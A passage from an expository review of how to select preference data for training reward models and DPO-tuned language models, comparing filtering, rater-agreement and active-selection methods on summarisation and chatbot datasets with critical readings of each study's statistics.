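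The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes Selective DPO, a rule that keeps the comparisons that are easiest to learn. It splits the data in half, trains a model on each half, and measures each model's loss on the other half. It repeats this for three different splits in total, averages the losses, and drops the comparisons with the highest averages. When the researchers dropped half of UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers rated by GPT-4, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for a model based on Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for one based on Llama 3 8B. Part of the gain came from longer answers, and correcting for length reduced it from about 16 points to 12 for Mistral and from about 10 to 7 for Llama.

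Gao and colleagues argue that the dropped comparisons are too difficult for the model, and that rating mistakes are not the main problem. Larger models could use more of these comparisons, with the best share of the data to keep rising from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. If most ratings in the hardest 40% of comparisons were wrong, swapping the chosen and rejected answers should have helped, but it didn't. This test can't rule out noise, though, because when two answers are about equally good, neither choice is right and swapping them changes little. The researchers also ran the test on a small, carefully curated dataset, where they would expect few mistakes.

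BeeS, the rule in *Less is More*, keeps comparisons with a clear winner according to two separate sources. One is a publicly available reward model that the researchers did not train. The other is the margin m from a small model that has had DPO training on 2,000 random comparisons. BeeS converts each source's margin into a rough probability that the human choice was right, and combines the two:

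P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Combining two probabilities of 0.9 gives 0.99, while combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5. A margin of −2 or lower counts as a probability of zero, so strong disagreement with the rater from either source is enough to rule out a comparison.

*DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach to Selective DPO and selects comparisons that are hard for the untrained model. It calculates how much more often each token appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones across the dataset. It then multiplies that difference by the average log-probability the model gives the token over an answer, and sums the results for all tokens. A low total means the model gives little probability to the kind of words people prefer. DEFT keeps the 5% of comparisons with the lowest totals and also adds the total to the training loss.

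Zhu and colleagues tested DEFT on HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between chatbot answers, with extra answers by ChatGPT added. Filtering alone raised the average score from a reward model from 70.6 to 72.4, and the added loss term raised it to 72.7. Training time fell from about 49 hours to just over 3. However, the score on the harmlessness part of the test fell from 74.2 to 71.5. They also had people judge 500 answers, and DEFT won more often than it lost, with many ties. Their main comparisons include two other filters but not a random 5% of the data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the filtering rule.

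BALIGN is instead meant to stop a model from losing general skills, such as mathematics and coding, while it learns people's preferences. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) give each comparison a three-part risk score. The score is higher if the starting model already strongly favours one answer, if the answers differ a lot in length, or if the wording resembles the general material the model should remember. BALIGN keeps the 5% of comparisons with the lowest risk.

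The same study compared three of these rules on HH-RLHF. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons in which the trained model assigned a higher probability to the answer people chose.

| Comparisons used for training | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.6 | 45.3 | 62.8 | 44.1 |
| All | 65.4 | 53.9 | 66.2 | 52.2 |
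| Random 5% | 64.8 | 52.3 | 64.8 | 47.6 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 67.3 | 55.8 | 66.2 | 53.0 |
| BeeS, 5% | 66.0 | 54.6 | 65.7 | 50.6 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 66.3 | 56.1 | 66.2 | 52.5 |

The gains look much smaller on this measure, which is close to the one OpenAI used. Selective DPO beat the full dataset by between 0 and 1.9 points, and with Qwen, BeeS did worse than the full dataset. A random 5% was always worse than the full dataset, by 0.6 to 4.6 points. At OpenAI's rate of 1.1 points per doubling, cutting the data to 5% would lose about 4.8 points. All three rules beat the random baseline every time, so they select comparisons that are more useful than average.

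### Why the results conflict

The kind of task can't be the whole explanation, because the most dramatic result comes from the TL;DR comparisons. In *Less is More*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 comparisons chosen by BeeS won 83.25% of the time, with GPT-4 as judge. It won 46.5% of the time when trained on 2,000 random comparisons, and only 36.75% when trained on all 92,858. The test used 400 posts, so the standard error of each win rate is at most 2.5 points, and random variation in which posts were chosen can't account for gaps this large.

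Bad ratings alone can't explain why training on 46 times as much data gave a worse summariser, because a random sample contains the same proportion of them as the full dataset. The amount of training is a more likely cause. Each model went through its data twice, so the one trained on the full dataset had about 46 times as many updates and more opportunity to overfit or drift. The amount of training also complicates the results of the BALIGN study. Training Llama on all the helpfulness data lowered its score on general tests by 5.4 points, while training on a random 5% lowered it by 2.1. BALIGN reduced the drop to 0.9 points, but more than half of its improvement over the full dataset came from training on less data.

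BeeS's lead over the random sample is harder to dismiss, because both models trained on 2,000 comparisons. Much of the lead seems to come from the outside reward model. Choosing comparisons by that model's margin alone gave a win rate of 66.25%, while using only the small DPO model's margin gave 30.75%, well below random. The outside model learned from a large amount of other preference data, so BeeS in effect adds that knowledge to the 2,000 human ratings. OpenAI's filters used only its raters' confidence and their record of agreement. BeeS also removes comparisons where the rater's choice differs from the outside model's, which may make the summariser score better with another AI judge without making people like its summaries more.

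A poor choice of only 2,000 comparisons can also do a lot of harm. One alternative rule in the same experiment favoured comparisons in which the post increased the predictability of the rejected summary more than that of the chosen one. The resulting summariser won 1.75% of the time, probably because it had learned to prefer summaries with little connection to the post.

A broader test of filtering also produced mixed results. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets of chatbot answers and trained Llama 3 8B on each with DPO. Judged by the average score from a separate reward model, cleaning beat the original data in only 22 of the 52 cases, even though the researchers reported the best of four filter strengths for some methods. Only one method improved the score on all four datasets. It removes a comparison when more than half of six public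 reward models score the rejected answer higher. Like BeeS, it uses knowledge from outside the dataset. Swapping the two answers instead of removing the comparison gave worse results on every dataset. On one of them, the average score was 6.3 with no cleaning, 8.5 with removal and 3.2 with swapping.

Differences in rater noise may explain some of the conflict, but they don't seem to be the main factor. OpenAI's screening left few ratings bad enough to be worth removing, while UltraFeedback is known to contain mistakes. If noise mattered most, filtering should help least on the carefully collected TL;DR comparisons, but BeeS had its largest gain there. On HH-RLHF, *Less is More* reports a win rate of 90.25% for BeeS and 92% for the full dataset.

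The training method probably matters more. OpenAI's reward model only had to rank summaries, not write them, so it could lose unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, without making the summariser worse. In DPO, the model trained on the comparisons is also the one people will use, so every harmful update directly affects its writing.

Noise also does damage that OpenAI's measure would miss. *Less is More* explains that random errors in ratings make a model underestimate how much better one answer is than another. If all the gaps between scores shrink by the same proportion, the ranking and the reward model's accuracy stay the same, and a developer can compensate by lowering β when training the summariser. In DPO, however, smaller gaps mean that the model itself moves less towards the preferred answers. Choosing comparisons with large margins counteracts this, so it could improve a DPO model's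 writing even where it wouldn't improve a reward model's accuracy.

None of the four studies that proposed these rules trained a separate reward model on the comparisons it kept, and Gao and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to RLHF. A direct test would be to train three reward models with the same number of updates, one on BeeS's selection, one on a random selection of the same size and one on the full TL;DR data. The next step would be to train a summariser against each reward model and ask people which summaries they prefer.

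## Google's 2023 experiment: choosing comparisons by how far raters agreed

OpenAI filtered its data by the reliability of individual ratings and raters. A developer can also select comparisons by how far several raters agreed on them. Gooding and Mansoor, at Google Research, built training sets with high, low and mixed agreement from the TL;DR comparisons, and concluded that a range of agreement works best. Their results are good evidence against training only on comparisons that split raters, but they don't establish that deliberately choosing a range of agreement works better than choosing comparisons at random.

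### Agreement and the quality gap

Gooding and Mansoor argue that raters tend to agree when one summary is much better than the other. The road-trip summaries, which split raters 11–11, were similar in quality. In the paper's other example, based on a post about dating a married man, all 22 raters chose the same summary. It explains that the man is separated but still lives with his wife, and that the writer's friends don't support the relationship. The rejected summary leaves out the separation and has a confusing sentence about the friends.

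With this many votes, agreement is a fairly good guide to the gap between two summaries. If each rater independently picks the better summary with probability p, all 22 pick it with probability p²². That is below 5% unless p is at least 0.87, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.9 in Bradley–Terry reward. Agreement among three raters is a much weaker guide, because three people choosing at random will be unanimous a quarter of the time.

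Agreement also depends on the raters, who may want different things from a summary, and some of whom may be careless. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined this in HelpSteer3, a set of human choices between chatbot answers. The researchers held back one rater's choice in a comparison. When the other raters agreed with each other, the strength of their preference helped to predict that choice. But a strong preference could come from a large quality gap or from unusually little noise, and the researchers could not separate the two with this data.

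People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

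### Four training sets

Gooding and Mansoor used only comparisons that more than one person had rated, and built four training sets of 2,000:

- MAX has the comparisons with the highest agreement, with priority for those with many ratings.
- MIN has those with the lowest agreement, again with priority for many ratings.
- DIST has a spread of agreement that reflects the source data.
- RAND is a random sample.

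Google's researchers trained a reward model on each set, starting from T5-XXL, a Google language model with 13 billion parameters. They tested all four on 1,267 other comparisons chosen at random. They don't explain how they picked a winner when votes were tied, which matters most for MIN because an 11–11 comparison has no majority choice.

The DIST reward model learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy. MIN was clearly the worst, with RAND and MAX in between. Gooding and Mansoor published accuracy only as curves, without error bars. With 1,267 test comparisons, the standard error at 70% accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between the top three could easily be due to chance. DIST and RAND also have a slight advantage on the random test set, because it has a similar mix of easy and hard comparisons to the ones they trained on.

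### Which aspects of quality the reward models learned

Gooding and Mansoor then checked whether the four reward models had learned to reward the same qualities. They used *SummEval* (2020), a dataset in which three experts scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence (how well the summary fits together as a whole), consistency (whether its facts match the source), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (whether it selects the important content).

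The measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the reward model and the experts rank everything the same way, 0 means their rankings are unrelated, and −1 means their rankings are opposite. The table gives the results for each reward model at its most accurate point in training, with the simplest version of ROUGE for comparison.

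| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| DIST | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| RAND | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| MIN | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| None (ROUGE-1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

DIST did best on coherence and relevance, which automatic metrics usually measure badly, while MAX did best on consistency. Gooding and Mansoor concluded that the choice of comparisons affects which aspects of quality a reward model learns, and that a developer might be able to target particular aspects.

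MAX's high correlation with consistency may partly come from scoring copied text highly. The four summarisers in *SummEval* that copy whole sentences had the four highest consistency scores. A simple measure of the length of copied passages has a correlation of 0.65 with consistency, not far below MAX's 0.75. OpenAI's raters had favoured copying in 2019, and a reward model trained on clear-cut comparisons could have learned a similar shortcut. But MAX may have learned more than that, because its correlation with coherence is 0.35, compared with only 0.16 for the copying measure.

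### How far to trust the differences

The correlations are based on very few data points. Gooding and Mansoor probably averaged each summariser's scores and then ranked the summarisers, because almost all their figures for ROUGE match those in *SummEval*, which used that method. According to *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (2022), the dataset has 17 summarisers, which makes 136 pairs. On that basis, DIST put 13 more pairs in the right order than MAX did on coherence, and MAX put 27 more in the right order than DIST did on consistency. A reward model whose ranking had no relation to the experts' would still typically have a correlation about 0.18 away from zero by chance.

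Comparisons on consistency are especially fragile. Ten of the 17 summarisers average between 4.90 and 4.99 out of 5, so about a third of the pairs differ by less than a tenth of a point.

Comparing RAND with DIST helps show how large the noise is. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the two have a similar mix of agreement, because relatively few comparisons had repeat ratings to choose from. Their reward models should therefore behave alike if the mix is what matters, but RAND scored 0.69 on consistency and DIST only 0.35. That difference is almost as large as the one between MAX and DIST.

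Gooding and Mansoor report no repeated runs, so DIST's low score may be due to chance in a single training run. OpenAI's reward models had varied from run to run. The correlations from earlier in training show a similar pattern, but they come from the same four runs, so they can't rule out chance.

Random selection (RAND) also had the highest correlation averaged over the four qualities, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both DIST and MAX, although DIST had the best accuracy.

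The result for MIN is more convincing. It had the lowest accuracy and correlation on every quality, and did worst in the final test of the summariser. This fits the calculation that near-ties give very little information per rating. Tied or nearly tied votes may also have made MIN's training labels close to random.

### The effect on the summariser

For the last test, Gooding and Mansoor trained a summariser against each reward model. They used T5-small, a much smaller relative of T5-XXL, and first trained it to write summaries using OpenAI's filtered set of Reddit posts. They measured the results with three versions of ROUGE, which count the words, the pairs of words and the length of the longest sequence that a summary shares with a reference summary.

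The summariser trained with DIST reached the highest scores on all three versions before it began to overfit, and the one trained with MIN had the lowest. MAX brought no improvement on the second and third versions, despite its good accuracy. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that reward models trained on comparisons with high rater agreement risk learning superficial signs of quality.

ROUGE is a poor way to test this idea, since it had done no better than chance at predicting people's preferences between summaries from OpenAI's RLHF-trained model. People did not judge the final summaries, so it is unknown whether they would have preferred those from DIST.

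Measuring agreement also takes many ratings, since 2,000 comparisons at 22 votes each would require 44,000. To reduce this number, Gooding and Mansoor propose creating comparisons with a large quality gap automatically and saving raters for the subtle ones. For example, a program could make a summary ungrammatical and label the original as better. They did not test this approach. It would have raters concentrate on close comparisons, which helped the reward model least when used alone but may be more useful in combination with easy ones.

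### Unanimous ratings in a chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on training chatbots with distinct personalities for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, tests high agreement more directly. For each pair of replies, three raters judged which was more engaging. The researchers trained some reward models only on pairs where all three raters agreed, and others on all the pairs, using one randomly chosen rating for each.

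The two approaches did almost equally well when tested on unanimous pairs. One type of reward model reached 70.9% accuracy with unanimous ratings and 71.0% with random ones, up from 66.8% before this training. The figures for a second type were 72.9% and 72.5%, up from 67.1%. The unanimous set was smaller, so each pair in it may have been more useful. But to find those pairs, the researchers collected three ratings per pair and discarded the pairs that split the raters, so a developer who pays for each rating would do better to collect one per pair.

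The choice of test set made more difference than the choice of training data. On a test set with one random rating per pair, the first type of reward model improved by 1.2 points at most, compared with about 4 points on pairs whose raters all agreed. Noise in the test ratings hid most of the improvement. Gooding and Mansoor's random test set probably made the differences between their reward models look smaller for the same reason.

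The researchers warn that engagement is unusually subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Summarising requires some of both.

A developer can also use rater agreement without discarding any comparisons because of it. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats agreement as a sign of how strong each preference is and trains the reward model on comparisons ranked by strength. Performance improved as the rankings grew longer.

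### Choosing by predicted gap

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, seem to contradict Gooding and Mansoor. They trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, the collection of choices between chatbot answers, and kept the comparisons where its scores for the two answers differed most. They then trained a new reward model on those comparisons and used it to train a chatbot with PPO.

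The table shows the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answer to the one people had chosen in the original data. For the random and large-gap selections, it shows the best result among several training set sizes.

| Starting model | All comparisons | Random selection | Largest predicted gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
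| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The advantage over random selection is between 6 and 9 points. With 512 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, and the advantage appears with all three models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The selected comparisons improved the reward model's "calibrated accuracy", the average probability it gave to the answer people chose, but did not make the model noticeably more accurate. Calibrated accuracy can rise when a reward model spreads its scores further apart, even if it ranks every answer as before. Wider gaps also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, so some of the chatbot's improvement may have come from stronger optimisation.

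Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. A single rating records a win or a loss, while an ideal training signal would use the true probability p that people prefer one answer. They measure the expected squared error this causes in the reward model's loss as

error = [Var(p) + (E(p) − 1)²] × E[Δ²]

where Δ is the predicted gap in reward. The first factor shrinks when most comparisons have a clear winner, and Lin and colleagues take this as the reason to prefer large gaps. But the second factor grows with the gap. For a single comparison whose probability the reward model has predicted correctly, the error is (1 − p)²Δ². This is zero for an exact tie, largest at a gap of about 1.3, and small again for very large gaps. By this formula, a gap of 0.3 causes less error than a gap of 3, so the case for large gaps has to rest on the experiments.

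These experiments conflict less with Gooding and Mansoor's than they first appear to. The best results came from keeping between 40% and 60% of roughly 120,000 comparisons, which left at least 48,000, probably with a wide range of difficulty. Keeping less than about half tended to reduce performance, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward model then learned an oversimplified idea of what people want. When they kept the comparisons with the smallest gaps, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. Both studies found that near-ties make very poor training data on their own.

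A predicted gap is only a rough substitute for agreement. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 comparisons 12 times each. It chose the same answer every time for more than half of the comparisons in the top fifth by predicted gap, and for just under 40% of those in the bottom fifth. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found an even weaker link with human raters. Reward models predicted similar gaps whether raters agreed or disagreed, even after training on every rater's choice. Keeping the comparisons with the largest predicted gaps could therefore retain many that raters dispute.

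Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite rule. They kept the 10% of comparisons with the smallest implicit reward gaps, as measured by a model already trained with DPO. Training on this subset beat training on all the data in more than two thirds of cases across four datasets, which did not include the TL;DR comparisons.

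They argue that DPO gives a comparison less weight as the model scores the preferred answer further above the rejected one, so training on clear cases changes the model little. But the size of a training update also depends on how much the two answers differ, so near-copies may change it little too. The rule ranks these score gaps from most negative to most positive, so it picks comparisons where the model scores the rejected answer higher before near-ties. Those comparisons could be valuable corrections or rating mistakes.

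*Less is More* reports tests on the TL;DR summaries in which choosing comparisons with small gaps worked less well than choosing at random. Each test used 2,000 comparisons and the same training method, DPO. Choosing comparisons with gaps near zero gave win rates of 42% and 43%, depending on which model measured the gap, while random selection gave 46.5%. Choosing those where the model most strongly disagreed with the rater gave 22% and 20%.

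### Agreement between automated evaluators

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced human raters with a language model. Its method, DMAPO, selects single answers instead of pairs. Three copies of the model, Qwen3-8B, score each answer from 1 to 10, one copy for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looks for flaws and can lower all three scores by up to 0.15. DMAPO labels an answer good if every score is at least 7 and bad if every score is at most 4. It discards all other answers and any whose scores vary too much.

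Only 1,871 of 54,236 answers passed. The researchers used them to train Mistral 7B with KTO, a method that learns from answers marked good or bad. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions that GPT-4o scores out of 10, the model scored 7.50, compared with 7.10 when trained on a random selection of the same size and 7.41 before KTO training. On IFEval, which checks answers against fixed rules, it followed 57.3% of prompts correctly, compared with 52.8% with random selection. These are averages over four training runs, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs.

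Agreement means something different in DMAPO, though. Gooding and Mansoor's raters all answered the same question about the same two summaries, whereas DMAPO's evaluators assess answers on different criteria. They agree when an answer is good or bad in every respect, so the rule mainly selects extremes. The evaluators are also copies of one model and probably miss the same problems.

The source of the improvement is unclear too. Without the fourth evaluator, the method kept 2,043 answers and scored 7.24 on MT-Bench. Most of the gain over random selection came from that evaluator's correction, which was at most 0.15 points and reduced the selection by only 172 answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, DMAPO scored 7.80, slightly below the untouched model's 7.85. The tests covered general instructions and used other language models as the main judges, so they are little help in deciding which summaries people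 should rate.

### The rating interface changes agreement

Agreement also depends on the interface raters use. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave a new interface to six trained raters who had at least six months' experience evaluating summaries. The old interface had raters pick the best of five summaries. The new one let them rank as many of the best as they liked, and highlight a word to see everywhere it appeared in the source and the summaries. The raters judged summaries of 500 documents with each interface, with three ratings per document.

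The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa fell from an average of 0.59 to 0.46 with the new interface. If raters picked each of the five positions equally often, this would mean they agreed on the best summary about 57% of the time instead of 67%. Kappa was 0.52 over the last 100 ratings with the new interface, which suggests that some of the drop came from unfamiliarity. The task had also become harder, so the study can't isolate the effect of the interface.

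A rule such as "keep only unanimous comparisons" could therefore select different data if the software or instructions changed, even with the same raters. Raters' opinions of a tool may not show whether it helps. All six praised the highlighting, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that raters may have felt pressure to please their employer.

The new interface also recorded how often raters changed their minds about the best summary, and these changes were significantly related to how much raters agreed. If larger studies confirm this, a developer could identify difficult comparisons from one person's behaviour, without paying several people to rate each one.

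## Asking about comparisons the model is unsure of: early interactive tools and DeepMind's 2022 test

Gooding and Mansoor could choose comparisons by agreement only because several people had already rated each one. Active selection chooses comparisons before anyone has rated them, using the current model's predictions about them. Its simplest form sends people the comparisons with the least certain predictions. This worked well in some early tools that learned what one reader wanted from one set of documents, although a computer program usually simulated the reader. When DeepMind tried similar rules on the TL;DR comparisons in 2022, none clearly beat random selection.

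### Learning what one reader wants

In *APRIL*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) built a summariser that adapts to one reader and one set of news articles. For example, a reader who wants a summary about President Kennedy's assassination needs to know that Lee Harvey Oswald shot him, but this matters less to a reader who wants one about Kennedy's childhood. A reader won't answer thousands of questions to get one summary, so APRIL had to learn from 10 to 100 answers. An earlier method, SPPI, had needed hundreds of thousands of answers on other language tasks, partly because it made one small update from each answer and then discarded it.

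APRIL has two stages. In the first, the reader compares pairs from a pool of 10,000 candidate summaries, each consisting of sentences from the articles. After each answer, the program refits a Bradley–Terry reward model that is much simpler than OpenAI's:

r(y) = w · φ(y)

Here φ(y) is a list of 200 numbers recording which common two-word phrases appear in summary y, and w gives each phrase a weight. In the second stage, after the reader has finished answering, reinforcement learning trains the summariser on 5,000 practice summaries, rewarding each by its place in the predicted ranking. APRIL also blends the learned scores with a hand-written formula that rewards coverage of the articles and penalises repetition. Without this blending, rankings learned from ten answers were never better than the formula's.

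To pick the next pair, APRIL calculates how uncertain the reward model is about each summary:

p(y) = σ(r(y))

uncertainty(y) = the smaller of p(y) and 1 − p(y)

The reader then sees the two summaries with the highest uncertainty, meaning those that score closest to zero. Gao and colleagues treat p(y) as the chance that y is the best summary, but this is only a rough guide because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. The rule may instead work because a phrase's weight probably stays near zero until the reader has compared summaries that differ on it, so summaries full of untested phrases score near zero and come up early. The drawback is that a thoroughly tested summary whose good and bad phrases cancel out also comes up early.

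The readers in the main experiments were programs. They judged each summary by a quality score U, which combined three versions of ROUGE measured against summaries by experts and had a practical maximum of about 3. A perfect reader always chose the summary with the higher score. Other simulated readers answered at random on a fixed share of pairs, or made more mistakes when the two summaries were close in quality:

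P(A over B) = σ((U(A) − U(B)) / m)

A larger m means more mistakes. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and true rankings after 100 questions, averaged over 50 sets of articles. Spearman's correlation has the same scale as Kendall's. With no questions, the formula reached 0.304.

| Simulated reader | Random pairs | Pairs with a large predicted gap | Most uncertain summaries |
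|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.377 | 0.490 | 0.587 |
| Answers 30% of pairs at random | 0.312 | 0.396 | 0.476 |
| Mistakes mostly on close pairs, m = 0.3 | 0.339 | 0.404 | 0.467 |
| Mistakes mostly on close pairs, m = 1 | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.331 |

Choosing by uncertainty was far better than choosing at random with the first three readers. With the last reader, most of the advantage disappeared, and SPPI's rule of favouring large predicted gaps did equally well. That reader made more mistakes, especially on close pairs. The large-gap rule caught up because it avoids those pairs.

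The full system, which used uncertainty to choose pairs, matched or beat SPPI using 10 questions to SPPI's 100. But the two systems differ in much more than how they choose pairs, so this is weak evidence about the selection rule. The one test with people is weak evidence for the same reason. Seven readers all preferred APRIL's summaries to SPPI's on three topics, but a perfect simulated reader had answered the questions that produced both sets of summaries.

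### How real readers compare with simulated ones

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, compared the simulation with human judgements. Twelve readers each judged ten pairs of summaries, taking an average of 43 seconds per pair. Their choices matched ROUGE more often when the gap in quality was wide. For example, 7 of the 12 chose the higher-scoring summary in a pair with a gap of about 1 on a ten-point scale, and all 12 did in a pair with a gap of about 5.

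The simulated reader that best fitted these choices had m = 2.14 on the ten-point scale, which is about 0.64 on the scale used in 2018. Real readers therefore seem to fall between the last two rows of the table. Choosing by uncertainty helped a lot at one end of that range and hardly helped at the other. The estimate comes from only ten pairs, which is too few to show where in the range real readers fall.

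The 2019 version of APRIL also changed how it chose pairs. Each question kept one summary from the previous question and added a new one, so a reader who answered N questions read N + 1 summaries instead of 2N. The researchers scored each possible new summary on four features:

- its predicted gap in quality from the old summary
- how different its wording was from the old summary's
- how close it was to other candidates, to avoid oddities
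- its uncertainty

They tried 56 ways of weighting these. The best gave 0.6 to difference in wording, 0.2 each to closeness and uncertainty, and nothing to the predicted gap. After 100 questions, it reached a rank correlation of 0.320, compared with 0.319 for difference in wording alone, so the final system ignored uncertainty. Summaries with different wording are more likely to differ clearly in quality, which makes people's answers more reliable, and they expose the reward model to a wider range of phrases.

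The researchers used the simulated reader fitted to people to measure how much the answers improved the finished summaries. On the articles from 2004, the average ROUGE-1 score was 0.373 with no questions, 0.388 with 10 and 0.407 with 100. A summariser trained directly on the true quality scores reached 0.492. Ten answers closed about an eighth of the gap, and a hundred closed just over a quarter.

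This time, seven real readers also answered ten questions each on three topics. They preferred the resulting summary to one made without their answers in 15 of 21 cases. If they had chosen at random, a result at least this favourable would happen about 4% of the time, so the questions probably helped. On one topic, most of them preferred the new summary even though its average ROUGE-based score was lower, so the simulated reader's choices can differ from a person's. Neither study asked real readers about randomly chosen pairs, so neither tested with people whether active selection works better than random selection.

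### When uncertainty does worse than chance

Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, found that APRIL's original uncertainty rule could waste questions. A summary of middling quality keeps a score near zero however often the reader has judged it, so the rule keeps selecting it. The Bradley–Terry model gives each summary a single score, without measuring how much evidence supports that score.

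They replaced it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each candidate's quality with a margin of error. They also stopped trying to rank every candidate accurately, because a reader who wants one good summary doesn't need an accurate ranking of the bad ones. To check this, the researchers gave the same low reward to a growing share of the candidates, starting with the worst, before training a summariser. Its results improved until that share reached about 90%.

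Their preferred rule compares the current best candidate, b, with the candidate a that has the largest expected improvement:

improvement(a) = s × [z × Φ(z) + n(z)], where z = (f(a) − f(b)) / s

Here f is predicted quality, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two, and Φ and n are the cumulative probability and density of the normal distribution. Suppose a candidate's predicted quality is 1 point below the best. If s is 0.5, the expected improvement is about 0.004, but if s is 2 it is about 0.4. Under this rule, questions therefore go to candidates that might turn out to be the best, and not to those whose quality is uncertain but almost certainly lower.

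The simulated reader here chose the better summary 66% of the time. The researchers scored the top 1% of each predicted ranking on a scale where 1 is ideal. When the program started from a modern automatic scorer called SUPERT, the original uncertainty rule scored 0.588 on the 2004 articles after 20 questions. Random selection with the same Bradley–Terry model scored 0.684, and SUPERT alone scored 0.657. The uncertainty rule also did worse than SUPERT alone on the other two collections of articles. With a weaker starting formula, it slightly beat random selection on all three collections. Expected improvement did best from both starting points, scoring 0.717 on the 2004 articles with SUPERT.

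Separating reducible uncertainty from noise wasn't enough to fix the problem. The researchers also tried a rule called expected information gain, which chooses the pair whose answer should most reduce the model's reducible uncertainty. It beat random selection on summaries when both used the Gaussian process, but did far worse than random at choosing the best of 100 answers to questions on an online forum about Apple products. The starting point was a strong language model that picked the right answer 40% of the time. Ten comparisons chosen by information gain cut this to 8%, while ten random comparisons left it at 41% and ten chosen by expected improvement raised it to 61%.

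The rule had used its few questions to compare poor answers whose predicted quality was very uncertain. Each time the simulated reader chose the better of two poor answers, the winner's predicted quality rose, sometimes above that of good answers the reader hadn't seen. More questions would eventually have corrected this.

Expected improvement suits a search for the best summary of one set of articles. It doesn't directly apply to training a general summariser, which needs a reward model that works on thousands of unseen posts. Simpson and colleagues' simulated reader made only random mistakes, and they warn that real readers may make systematic ones.

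### Reusing earlier data to save questions

Another way to ask fewer questions is to reuse existing data. In *Make The Most of Prior Data*, Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022) took a summariser trained on reference summaries and adapted it to new documents using a reader's choices between pairs of its summaries. Between questions, they mixed some of the old documents back into the training. They tried choosing these documents at random, by the lowest predicted reward for the current summary, and by similarity to the new documents.

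Random reuse made the summariser worse than no reuse, but both of the other rules improved it. On Reddit posts, a summariser that reused similar documents scored 28.6 on ROUGE-1 after 64 questions, compared with 26.0 without reuse. On US congressional bills, the scores after 96 questions were 30.3 with reuse and 29.4 without. The extra training took 30 minutes on the Reddit posts and 50 minutes on the bills.

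Nguyen and colleagues also created comparisons for the reward model automatically. They treated a document's own summary as better than a summary of a different document, and a longer summary as better than a shorter one. Adding these to comparisons between reference summaries and machine-written ones made the summariser improve faster. Gooding and Mansoor proposed something similar the following year for comparisons with a large quality gap. However, the length rule builds in the same preference for longer summaries that OpenAI had to correct for when it measured its win rates.

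A program again made the reader's choices. It picked the summary with the higher ROUGE score, except on 10% of pairs, where it chose at random. The experiments also measured success with ROUGE, so the results show that the summariser needed fewer questions to score well on ROUGE, which is a poor guide to which of two good summaries people will prefer.

### Three rules tested on the TL;DR comparisons

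Gleave and Irving tested active selection with real human ratings and a reward model meant for all posts and readers. They used OpenAI's released training split as the pool and revealed a rating only when a rule selected its comparison. Their program drew 16 comparisons at random, kept the one the rule ranked highest, and repeated this until it had 4,096. The 417-million-parameter reward model came from a small version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model.

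The first rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the comparison where the predicted probability of one summary winning is closest to 50%. Unlike APRIL's rule, it uses the difference between the two scores, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point.

The other two rules use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same task. Each reward model starts as a copy of the same language model with a different random final layer. For each reward model, every comparison has a 50% chance of counting double and a 50% chance of being left out. The reward models therefore learn from different halves of the data, and their disagreement should show where the data is inconclusive.

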